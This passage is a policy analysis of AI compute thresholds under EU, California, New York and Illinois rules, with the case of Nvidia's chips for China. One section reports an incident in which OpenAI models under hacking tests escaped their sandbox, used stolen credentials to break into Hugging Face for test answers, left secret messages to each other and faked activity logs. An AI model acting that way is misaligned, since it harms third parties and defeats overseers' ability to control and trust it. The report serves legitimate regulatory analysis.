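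The European Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic data if the data is not publicly accessible. This includes discarded data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count all 100. With the 1-trillion-parameter teacher, 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP produces 1.2 trillion tokens. If only one in ten is good enough to use, the developer counts the computation for all 1.2 trillion tokens but trains on 120 billion. California's SB 53 does not mention synthetic data. Its definition covers the original training run and later modifications, so a developer could reasonably conclude that generating the data beforehand doesn't count.

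Developers use synthetic data because good human writing is scarce and expensive, especially for subjects such as mathematics. As worded, the EU's exemption for public data seems to let a developer generate data, publish it, and train on it without counting the operations used to generate it toward the threshold. The Commission exempts public data because providers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public text, but that reason does not apply to a company that produced the data itself.

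*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) suggests normally exempting free public resources, but letting regulators count anything the same developer released within, for example, the six months before it began work on the new model. Publishing data to avoid the count would also give that data to competitors, which should deter many companies even without such a rule.

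Reinforcement learning requires scoring the model's practice answers, often with a separate reward model. The Commission does not count the compute used to train that reward model. Epoch AI considers this a significant omission because the quality of the scores determines what the main model can learn. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch's second problem with compute metrics is that developers now improve models through work outside the main training stages, namely distillation, synthetic data and reward models.

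Counting each of these would not fully solve the problem. Kimi K2's developers used other models to build practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Models can also sort and filter training data. The EU's general rule is broad enough to cover much of this work, but when several models use the same environments, a provider has to decide how much of the work contributed to each one.

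### Starting from an existing model

In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model begins as a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens, which took 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the larger model then gets its full 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP of training, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission counts the compute from both stages, and it does the same when a developer merges the parameters of several models.

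Developers expand existing models to avoid training larger ones from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this saves 20% to 76% of the training compute, depending on the technique. If it saved half, a developer could use 9 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model that took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch, and would stay below the EU threshold of 10^25 even if all the compute were counted. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend lowering that threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP for expanded models, or to 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest savings.

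That treats one efficient technique more harshly than others. A developer could save the same amount of compute with cleaner data or a better training algorithm and keep the ordinary threshold, so the rule would mainly encourage developers to use techniques it didn't list. Expansion is best seen as ordinary engineering that contributes to drift. It is gaming only if a developer uses it to hide earlier training from the count, and the EU's treatment of reused parameters already prevents that for a developer's own models.

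Compute is counted differently when a different company does the later training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose company A releases the example model at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and company B adds the 10% of reinforcement learning. B has used much less than a third, so it does not become the provider of a new model. A's total does not change either, because B wasn't acting on A's behalf.

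The resulting model was trained with a total of 1.056 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as when one company did all the training, yet neither company has the duties for systemic risk. The same is true if B adds anywhere between about 4% and 33%. If B adds 40%, it becomes a provider and must apparently count the training behind the parameters it started with, which brings its total to 1.344 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold.

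The European Commission expects a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to change the model significantly. It chose a relative test because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to exempt most companies that fine-tune models. This is reasonable for the thousands of businesses that adapt a model to their own documents, but the reasoning results above suggest that adding well under a third can matter a great deal.

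B cannot gain by remaining ignorant of A's figures. If B doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10^23 FLOP, far less than B's 9.6 × 10^23. A and B also can't simply divide a joint project between them, because work that B does for A counts as A's. In deciding who modified a model, the Commission considers who controls its parameters. Casper and colleagues similarly treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. A chain of independent companies is harder to deal with, because the Commission does not explain whether three successive additions of 30% by different companies should count separately or together.

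California's wording has a similar gap. If the first company trains a model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations and the second adds 10%, the total of 1.056 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model. But California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. On a plain reading, neither company qualifies, so the frontier model has no frontier developer. The same wording protects ordinary businesses from becoming frontier developers when they make small changes to a very large model. Legislators could keep that protection and close most of the gap by also covering companies whose own additions exceed a set amount.

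### Computation after release

A finished model can produce better answers if it uses more computation on each one, for instance by making ten attempts at a problem and selecting the best. In one mathematics test that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, making ten times as many attempts improved results as much as using five times the training compute. If that held for the example model, ten attempts would let it perform as well at mathematics as a model trained with 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Its training total would still be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, because the AI Act counts only computation before deployment.

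Epoch AI's third, broader criticism of compute metrics is that users encounter a model as part of a product, and a threshold based on training compute doesn't count what the product may add, such as web search, databases and a place to run code. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a Claude model much more useful for programming without any further training.

Companies adopt these methods because customers want better answers, and avoiding a threshold would rarely justify the cost. Unlike training, which a developer pays for once, the extra attempts add to the cost of every answer. A few very valuable or very dangerous uses might justify that expense, so these methods could still matter for risk even if developers rarely use them to avoid a threshold.

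Pistillo and Villalobos recommend converting the extra computation a model uses to answer into equivalent training computation and adding it to the training total. They estimate that using a hundred to a thousand times more computation per answer can replace about a hundred times as much training. Beyond that, general performance stops improving, but mathematics and coding can continue to benefit from much larger increases. The conversion therefore depends on the task and on the user, who can often choose how long a model works. A developer could not know before training whether the law would cover its model, and the same trained model could exceed the threshold at one setting but not at another. Regulators can address this more directly by testing a model with the tools and computation that users will have.

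### Seven principles for the count

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting the cost and compute of AI development. They did not write the principles for any particular law, and the EU follows only some of them.

| Casper and colleagues' principle | The EU's approach |
|---|---|
| Count everything the developer spends on the project, including discarded versions | Count what contributed to the model; leave out exploratory research and the training of teachers and reward models |
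| Leave out open resources that others provide free | Leave out public synthetic data, but count the training behind reused parameters |
| Leave out work that only reduces risks to society | Leave out safety tests, but count all training that updates the parameters |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Allow a 30% margin of error |
| Require itemised reports that an auditor can check | Require providers to document their assumptions, and to describe their method when they notify |
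| Set independent thresholds for cost and compute | Use compute alone |
| Update thresholds and standards regularly, such as every three or six months | Give the Commission power to update them, with no fixed schedule |

The broad first principle would add the compute used to train the teacher in the example to the student's count, for a total of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure did not include the training of R1, another DeepSeek model that V3 had learned from. The case shows that a narrow count can omit a teacher, but DeepSeek had not published R1's training cost at the time, so it doesn't show how much the omission mattered.

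The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended a narrower count that excludes discarded versions of a model. Casper and colleagues object that developers could then move more of their work into the excluded categories. But their own approach requires judgements about work shared between models. If a research project improves five later models, counting all of it five times exaggerates each model's compute, while dividing it by five gives the developer some choice over which models it counts toward. They accept that some cases will remain unclear, and rely on the itemised reports to expose doubtful choices.

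Separate thresholds for cost and compute would make it harder to avoid both. Synthetic data is cheap but takes a lot of computation, while data written by human experts is expensive but takes almost none. A developer could replace one with the other to stay below a single threshold, but doing so would raise the other measure.

The principle on safety work addresses the risk that the law could discourage precautions. Suppose the developer in the example skips the reinforcement learning but wants to train the model to refuse criminal requests, using 5% as many operations as the main run. Under the EU's rule, this safety training would bring the total to 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP and give the developer new duties, which it could avoid by leaving the training out.

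Fine-tuning would seldom determine whether a model crosses the threshold, since most fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the original compute. It could matter for a model within a few per cent of the threshold. The EU removes part of the problem by exempting compute used for evaluations and for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

Exempting safety training as well would give developers another way to game the threshold. Training a model to follow instructions can both reduce harmful answers and make the model more useful, so developers could label much of their ordinary work as safety training. Casper and colleagues would exempt only work that does not also increase capability, and would require developers to justify each exemption in a report that an auditor can check. A small fixed allowance for safety training might be easier to administer, but some developers would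 probably claim all of it regardless of what they did.

Even a perfect list of what to count would leave a margin of error. The European Commission lets providers estimate compute from the model's design or from the chips they used:

training compute = number of chips × time × top speed × share of top speed achieved

For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, would perform about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 28 days if they averaged 40% of that speed, and 1.03 × 10^25 if they averaged 43%. The Commission accepts an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. For a reported figure of 9.6 × 10^24, that allows a range from 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25. This permitted error is much larger than the 10% of reinforcement learning that decides the example's legal status.

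Providers must use their best judgement, so reporting a figure they believe is too low would break the rule. But a regulator would struggle to tell such a figure from an honest estimate, particularly without an agreed method. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses the need for standard methods and the difficulty of estimating compute for complex designs.

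### A model's identity and a vehicle's legal class

A vehicle's legal class depends mainly on the vehicle itself. NHTSA can count the seats and measure the ground clearance without knowing how the maker designed it. Whether a model passes a compute threshold depends on how developers produced it and, in the EU, can also depend on which company did the work. Two companies that split the work could both stay under the threshold, even if their model were identical to one that put a single company over it.

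CAFE's separate fleets for domestic and imported cars offer a closer comparison. Ford moved the Crown Victoria between them by changing parts suppliers, without changing the car's fuel use. A developer can likewise change a model's compute count by getting some of its ability from a teacher model, with little or no change in what the model can do. Ford's purchasing records showed where its parts came from, but a finished model's parameters don't show how many operations were used to produce them, so a regulator needs records from the training itself. This makes the itemised reports that Casper and colleagues propose especially useful.

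Regulators must also decide how much the treatment of one version of a product should depend on another. NHTSA now classifies the two-wheel-drive and four-wheel-drive versions of an SUV separately. Judging every version of an AI model separately could let a developer restart the compute count with each new student model. Treating a whole family as one model would prevent this, but it would give a student small enough to run on a phone the same legal status as its teacher.

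Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers could regulate model families or developers instead of individual models, but do not work out the details. Versions built on the same base model often behave alike, so testing each one separately would repeat much of the work. But a small amount of fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's behaviour considerably, and a regulator that tested only the base model would miss the change.

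## Has anyone designed a product to fit under a compute threshold?

Nvidia has twice designed AI chips to fit just under the limits in US export controls, which cap how powerful a chip American companies may sell to China without a licence. There is no comparable public case for AI models. Some leading models have used less training compute than the American threshold of 10^26 operations, but better methods and commercial pressure explain this at least as well as the law does.

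### Nvidia's chips for China

The export controls apply to a chip's speed, not to the total number of operations in a training run. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced them in October 2022 to slow China's progress in advanced computing, especially for military use. A chip needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, if it reached two limits at once:

- Processing performance of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on.
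- Interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips.

Interconnect speed matters because developers divide the training of a large model among thousands of chips, which must constantly share their results.

Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its interconnect ran at exactly 600 GB/s, so it reached both limits. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but a 400 GB/s interconnect. The rule didn't cover the A800 because a chip had to reach both limits. The newer H100 scored 15,824, more than three times the performance limit, and had a 900 GB/s interconnect. Its Chinese version, the H800, had the same score but also avoided the rule because Nvidia cut its interconnect to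 400 GB/s.

Buyers' tastes complicate nearly every example from the car industry, but they can't explain the A800. Its only notable difference from the A100 is a slower connection to other chips, so no customer with a free choice would prefer it at the same price. Nvidia also said publicly that the A800 met the government's test for export.

The slower interconnect served part of the rule's purpose by making large training runs less efficient, but it did not prevent them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software its engineers had written to use the slower connections as efficiently as possible.

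### What the change of metric achieved

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect limit. Any data-centre chip with a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slowly it communicated with other chips. This covered the A800 and the H800. BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a maker could have sold small, powerful chips that were each below the TPP limit, and buyers could have combined them.

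A chip needed a licence if it had a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Lighter requirements applied to chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia prepared three new chips for China, all of which avoided even the lighter requirements.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Nearest limit |
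|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.3 | TPP of 1,600 |

Each chip is within 4% of a limit. Three chips are too few for the statistical test that economists ran on Japanese cars, but it is very unlikely that all three came so close to different limits by chance.

Under the new metric, the chip Nvidia could sell was much less powerful. The H20 has 15% of the H800's processing performance, so a Chinese developer would need nearly seven times as many chips to do the same arithmetic. Nvidia could not have avoided this with a small design change, because BIS was now measuring the quality it most wanted to limit.

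But with interconnect speed no longer restricted, Nvidia gave the H20 the same 900 GB/s as the H100. Nvidia also gave the H20 faster memory, at 4,000 GB/s against the H100's 3,350. To produce each token of an answer, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory, and reading them often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 was therefore a weak chip for training models but a good one for running them. Its strength at running models became more valuable as developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates large numbers of practice answers.

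BIS could respond faster than a legislature. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI work, she would control the new chip the next day. In practice, the government took until April 2025 to tell Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and commitments it could no longer use. A few months later, the Trump administration agreed to license the chip in return for 15% of the revenue.

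In January 2026 BIS began to consider, case by case, applications to export chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, is well below both limits. This time the government set the limits to fit chips that were already on sale. The test now includes memory bandwidth, which corrects the omission that made the H20 attractive. The much higher performance limit reflects a change in trade policy, so it is little evidence of whether the 2023 metric worked.

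### Claude models below 10^26

There is much less evidence about AI models. The most important is Anthropic's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed this to better algorithms.

In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that algorithmic breakthroughs and efficiency gains could produce more capable, and riskier, models below California's threshold. Outside analysts then estimated that only a few models exceeded it, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major developers to cross it soon. If McCandlish's account is right, Anthropic reached the frontier in 2026 with several models that did not cross the threshold, which is consistent with drift.

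A developer that was gaming the threshold could also credit its algorithms, so that explanation alone doesn't show that Anthropic wasn't gaming it. Anthropic's other conduct makes gaming less likely. It publishes long safety reports on its major models without first checking whether a statute requires them, and a company gains very little by staying under a threshold to avoid a transparency report if it publishes one anyway. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the bill became law. A company can easily support a law that rarely applies to its products, but at the time people generally expected training runs to keep growing.

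### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5 is an earlier case, and outsiders have studied it in more detail. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, pre-training GPT-5 would have taken 10^27 FLOP if the trend had continued. Instead, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

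Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to better returns from post-training, the stage that follows pre-training on the main body of text. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new post-training methods, which train models to reason, let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance.

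In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match the result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same amount as before on post-training. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold reduction in pre-training spending is a rough estimate, because it comes from limited data and varies between tests.

That explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says this would have taken too long, because post-training a larger model requires slower and more expensive experiments and more high-quality training material. OpenAI was also under pressure because Anthropic's models had been better at coding. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer, believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weakness in coding as a "big disaster".

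The dates make gaming an unlikely explanation. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after President Trump revoked the executive order with the 10^26 threshold in January and before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September. OpenAI might have anticipated such a law, but GPT-4.5 probably exceeded 10^26 operations, which would have made the company a frontier developer regardless of how it trained GPT-5.

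OpenAI was not cutting back on computing overall, either. Epoch AI cites projections that its spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. A threshold for the final run does not measure that increase.

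The pattern extended beyond OpenAI. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a common estimate, these models each took less than 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up much of the compute budget. This offers a way to test for gaming later. If larger training runs become worthwhile again and a developer still keeps its models just below 10^26, better methods alone will no longer explain that choice.

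### The Hugging Face attack and California's reporting rule

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off their safety filters and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated system with no direct route to the internet.

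The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software packages and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and used stolen credentials to get in. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

According to the state, OpenAI had no duty to tell California about this. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports. The text of the law and the office's other statements suggest he meant that the attack fell outside the law's definition of an incident, not that the models had used too little compute.

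Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models. The law lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
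- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The attack killed and injured no one, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, which rules out the first three. The fourth is harder to dismiss because Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reports that the AI agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

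The law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED takes this to cover OpenAI's test. But OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would deceive it, so the exclusion may not apply. If it doesn't, California would have to decide whether breaking into one company for test answers showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that it was "far from clear" whether the incident triggered mandatory reporting in any of the three states with such laws, all of which define a critical safety incident the same way.

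The compute threshold might have excluded the attack as well. All four definitions apply only to frontier models, and OpenAI rarely publishes how much compute it uses in training, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the models involved were trained with more than 10^26 operations. If none were, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the attack even if people had died. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

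But neither Snow's remark nor the office's later statement mentions compute. The office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity problem at an AI company. The documented reason for the exclusion is therefore the definition of an incident, and the compute threshold is a possible second reason.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Mission Local understood her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. If she meant the compute threshold, her statement conflicts with the outside estimates that Carnegie cited, which put a few models above it.

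OpenAI's own proposal also focuses on incidents. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The change would cover a repeat of the attack by a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not by one trained with 9 × 10^25. AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December, would lower the threshold to 10^25 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*).

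In the EU, OpenAI did report the attack to the regulator, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required it to. But the EU has both a lower compute threshold and different rules on incidents, so the comparison does not show which made the difference. In both jurisdictions, whether OpenAI had to report depended on what legislators chose to cover. There is no sign that OpenAI designed its test or sized its models to avoid reporting.

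### What would separate gaming from drift

Bunching just below 10^26 operations would be the most direct sign of gaming, but testing for it requires accurate figures for training compute, and outside estimates are too rough. Suppose ten developers each trained a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and outsiders' estimates were wrong by up to a factor of two in either direction. The estimates could fall anywhere between 4.75 × 10^25 and 1.9 × 10^26, and the cluster would not show up in them.

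SB 53 doesn't fill the gap, because the transparency reports it requires don't have to include training compute. A report must give a model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a large frontier developer must add summaries of its risk assessments. In any case, the models that matter most for this test are those just below the threshold, and their developers don't have to publish a report at all.

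The AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models, including models below the threshold for systemic risk, to document their training compute and give the documentation to the European Commission on request. The Commission could therefore look for bunching near 10^25, which outsiders cannot do, but it would have only a few dozen models to study.

With so few models, a change in one developer's plans may be more informative than a pattern across the industry. Internal records could show that a company planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations and shortened it after its lawyers reviewed the plan. Moving work into uncounted categories would also be suspicious, particularly if it made development more expensive. A company that spent more on uncounted synthetic data than it saved on counted training would struggle to justify the choice on engineering grounds.

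### When would it pay to trim a training run?

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, argued in 2024 that developers would reduce compute whatever the law required. (He has since joined OpenAI, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026).) In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Ball contrasts compute thresholds with American banking rules that become stricter as a bank grows. Banks want to grow, so those rules discourage something they value. Developers already want to use less compute because it is a cost, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. Ball cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one-eighteenth of the parameters.

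Ball is right about the direction of the incentive, and that direction makes gaming harder to detect than in the car industry. A Japanese carmaker that added 110 kg to a car made it worse in most respects, so the weight rule was the obvious explanation. A developer that uses less compute can always say it did so to save money.

The argument is less convincing as a prediction that totals will keep falling. Frontier developers often put what they save into a better model, and OpenAI's growing research budget suggests that it reinvested its savings. Ball acknowledges that these companies aim for massive scale, but thinks even they have strong reasons to become more efficient.

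How much a threshold adds to this incentive depends on how far a developer would have to cut. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million, and that each doubling of compute is worth the same amount to the developer. Let c be the compute the developer would choose if there were no threshold, in units of 10^26. The profit it loses by cutting back to the threshold is then:

loss = $100 million × (c × ln c − c + 1)

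A developer that wanted 1.1 × 10^26 operations would lose about $0.5 million by trimming its run to fit under the threshold, because the last few operations in a well-planned run are worth barely more than they cost. A developer that wanted 2 × 10^26 would lose about $39 million. If complying with the law cost $5 million, trimming would save money only for developers that wanted up to about 1.33 × 10^26 operations. The dollar figures are illustrative, but they show why one would expect gaming from developers planning runs just over the threshold, not much larger ones.

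Trimming one model to fit under the threshold probably saves a leading company well under $5 million. In California, a large developer with another model above 10^26 still needs a safety framework, and mainly avoids a transparency report and the duty to report incidents with the trimmed model. The developer also still has duties in the EU for any model above 10^25.

Nvidia had far more at stake than AI developers. China and other restricted markets had provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue before the October 2023 rule, and Nvidia could not sell a chip above the limits there without a licence, which BIS was likely to refuse. This may explain why Nvidia redesigned its products within weeks while no AI developer is known to have done so. If so, the lack of gaming so far is weak evidence of how developers will respond to heavier duties, such as the yearly independent audits that Illinois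 will require from 2028.

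## Does adding a test of the developer's size close the gap?

A size test protects small companies from duties they may be unable to afford. But as three American states have written it, the test also gives developers a second way to avoid the heaviest duties, because they can stay below either the compute threshold or the revenue threshold. Revenue is also a weak guide to danger, because a laboratory can spend billions of investors' dollars on a model before it sells anything.

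### Two tiers in three states

In California, New York and Illinois, a frontier developer is in the upper tier, as a "large frontier developer", if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. Revenue from any business counts, so if a supermarket chain controls a developer, the chain's sales count towards the developer's total.

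The tiers differ in penalties as well as duties. Under the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act, only large frontier developers can be fined for missing documents or incident reports, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's fines also apply only to large frontier developers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). A smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law in both states, but neither law sets a fine for doing so.

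The revenue test also takes effect late. If a laboratory earns $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027, it does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, whatever it releases in the meantime. Illinois then allows it another 90 days before the audit requirement begins.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that all three states use the same revenue test, so a company that restructures to get below the threshold in one state gets below it in all three.

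### Both tests, or either one?

The four hypothetical firms below show what changes when a law requires both tests or only one. The compute threshold is 10^26 operations and the revenue threshold is $500 million.

| Firm | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Covered if both tests are required? | Covered if either is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | 5 × 10^26 | $10 billion | $6 billion | Yes | Yes |
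| Well-funded laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $20 million | $1.5 billion | No | Yes |
| Efficient developer | 8 × 10^25 | $2 billion | $1.2 billion | No | Yes |
| Retailer with its own small model | 10^24 | $50 billion | $100 million | No | Yes |

A rule that applies only to developers that meet both tests covers just the established developer, which can escape it by reducing either its largest training run or its counted revenue. The well-funded laboratory is exempt even though it has trained a model with twice the threshold amount of compute, as is a struggling start-up that has done the same. One real example of such a laboratory is Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, which had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product, though its training compute was not public.

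If meeting either test is enough for the rule to apply, the established developer has to get below both thresholds to escape it. The rule also covers the laboratory and the efficient developer, but it covers the retailer too, which poses no unusual risk. A small company that trained one model just over the compute threshold would also have the full set of duties.

The states reduce the problem by still requiring the laboratory to publish transparency reports and disclose critical safety incidents. But the efficient developer has no duties as a frontier developer, because both tiers apply the compute test first. A revenue test therefore doesn't reach developers whose better training methods let them build capable models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

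### How the revenue line reached $500 million

An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase to $500 million among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but it does not say which opponent asked for it.

Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected to any size test. They wanted the bill to focus on a model's risk, because small companies can build powerful models, and they gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Raising the revenue threshold moved the bill further from what they wanted. Anthropic, which supported the bill, approved of exempting smaller companies.

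The business groups could cite the expert group Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047. It had advised against generic developer-level thresholds, partly because they could miss small but important developers and could cover large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI, like the retailer in the table.

New York started with a better measure. *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (National Law Review, 2025) reports that the RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. At roughly $100 million per 10^26 operations, the well-funded laboratory's training run would have cost $200 million, so the Act would have covered the laboratory.

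According to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), Governor Hochul and legislative leaders agreed to replace this test with the $500 million revenue line when Hochul signed the bill in December 2025. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says the change reduces the number of developers that count as large. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews writes that the final changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the bill's sponsors wanted stronger safeguards. This pressure is good evidence that the industry wanted a weaker law, but it doesn't show who proposed the revenue test. Companies also had an innocent reason to prefer the test, since it gave them one definition to follow in both New York and California.

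### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a different measure of size. They argue that a law on frontier AI should cover companies based on their own characteristics rather than the compute behind a particular model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. This would cover the first three firms in the table and leave out the retailer, which is a better result than either combination of compute and revenue.

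They argue in part that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if a highly capable agent lacks dangerous biological knowledge that a much weaker model has. A rule that covers only the stronger model would not address the risk of combining them.

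Regulating the company also makes it less important where one model ends and the next begins. A covered developer could report on all its models at regular intervals, and again before any decision likely to increase their capabilities or risks substantially. It would then gain nothing by presenting a distilled or fine-tuned model as a new one, and its spending on compute for teacher models and synthetic data would count like any other spending.

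Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates many financial companies as a whole because their products change quickly and a failure in one part can spread to the rest. Regulators approve medicines one at a time because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory. A widely used AI system needs continuous monitoring, which makes it more like a bank's services than a drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan also count only five to ten frontier companies in the United States, and these companies change more slowly than their models.

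The state laws already require large developers to describe their cybersecurity and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that combining a model-based test with duties like these could be a sensible intermediate step.

A company that spends $1.1 billion on research could also try to get below the spending threshold by recording $150 million of engineers' pay as the cost of maintaining existing products. A legislature could discourage this by using the same definition of research as the federal research tax credit, because relabelling the work would then reduce the company's credit.

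A fixed dollar threshold also weakens as chips get cheaper, because $1 billion buys more training and increasingly capable developers can stay below the line. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect on a fixed compute threshold, because more developers can afford to cross it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that a company-based law would cover too little. If dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, a law for the largest companies would miss most of those developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, though they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Their proposal is a strong case for regulating the leading companies, but regulators would still need a way to identify dangerous models from other developers.

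### Which company is the developer?

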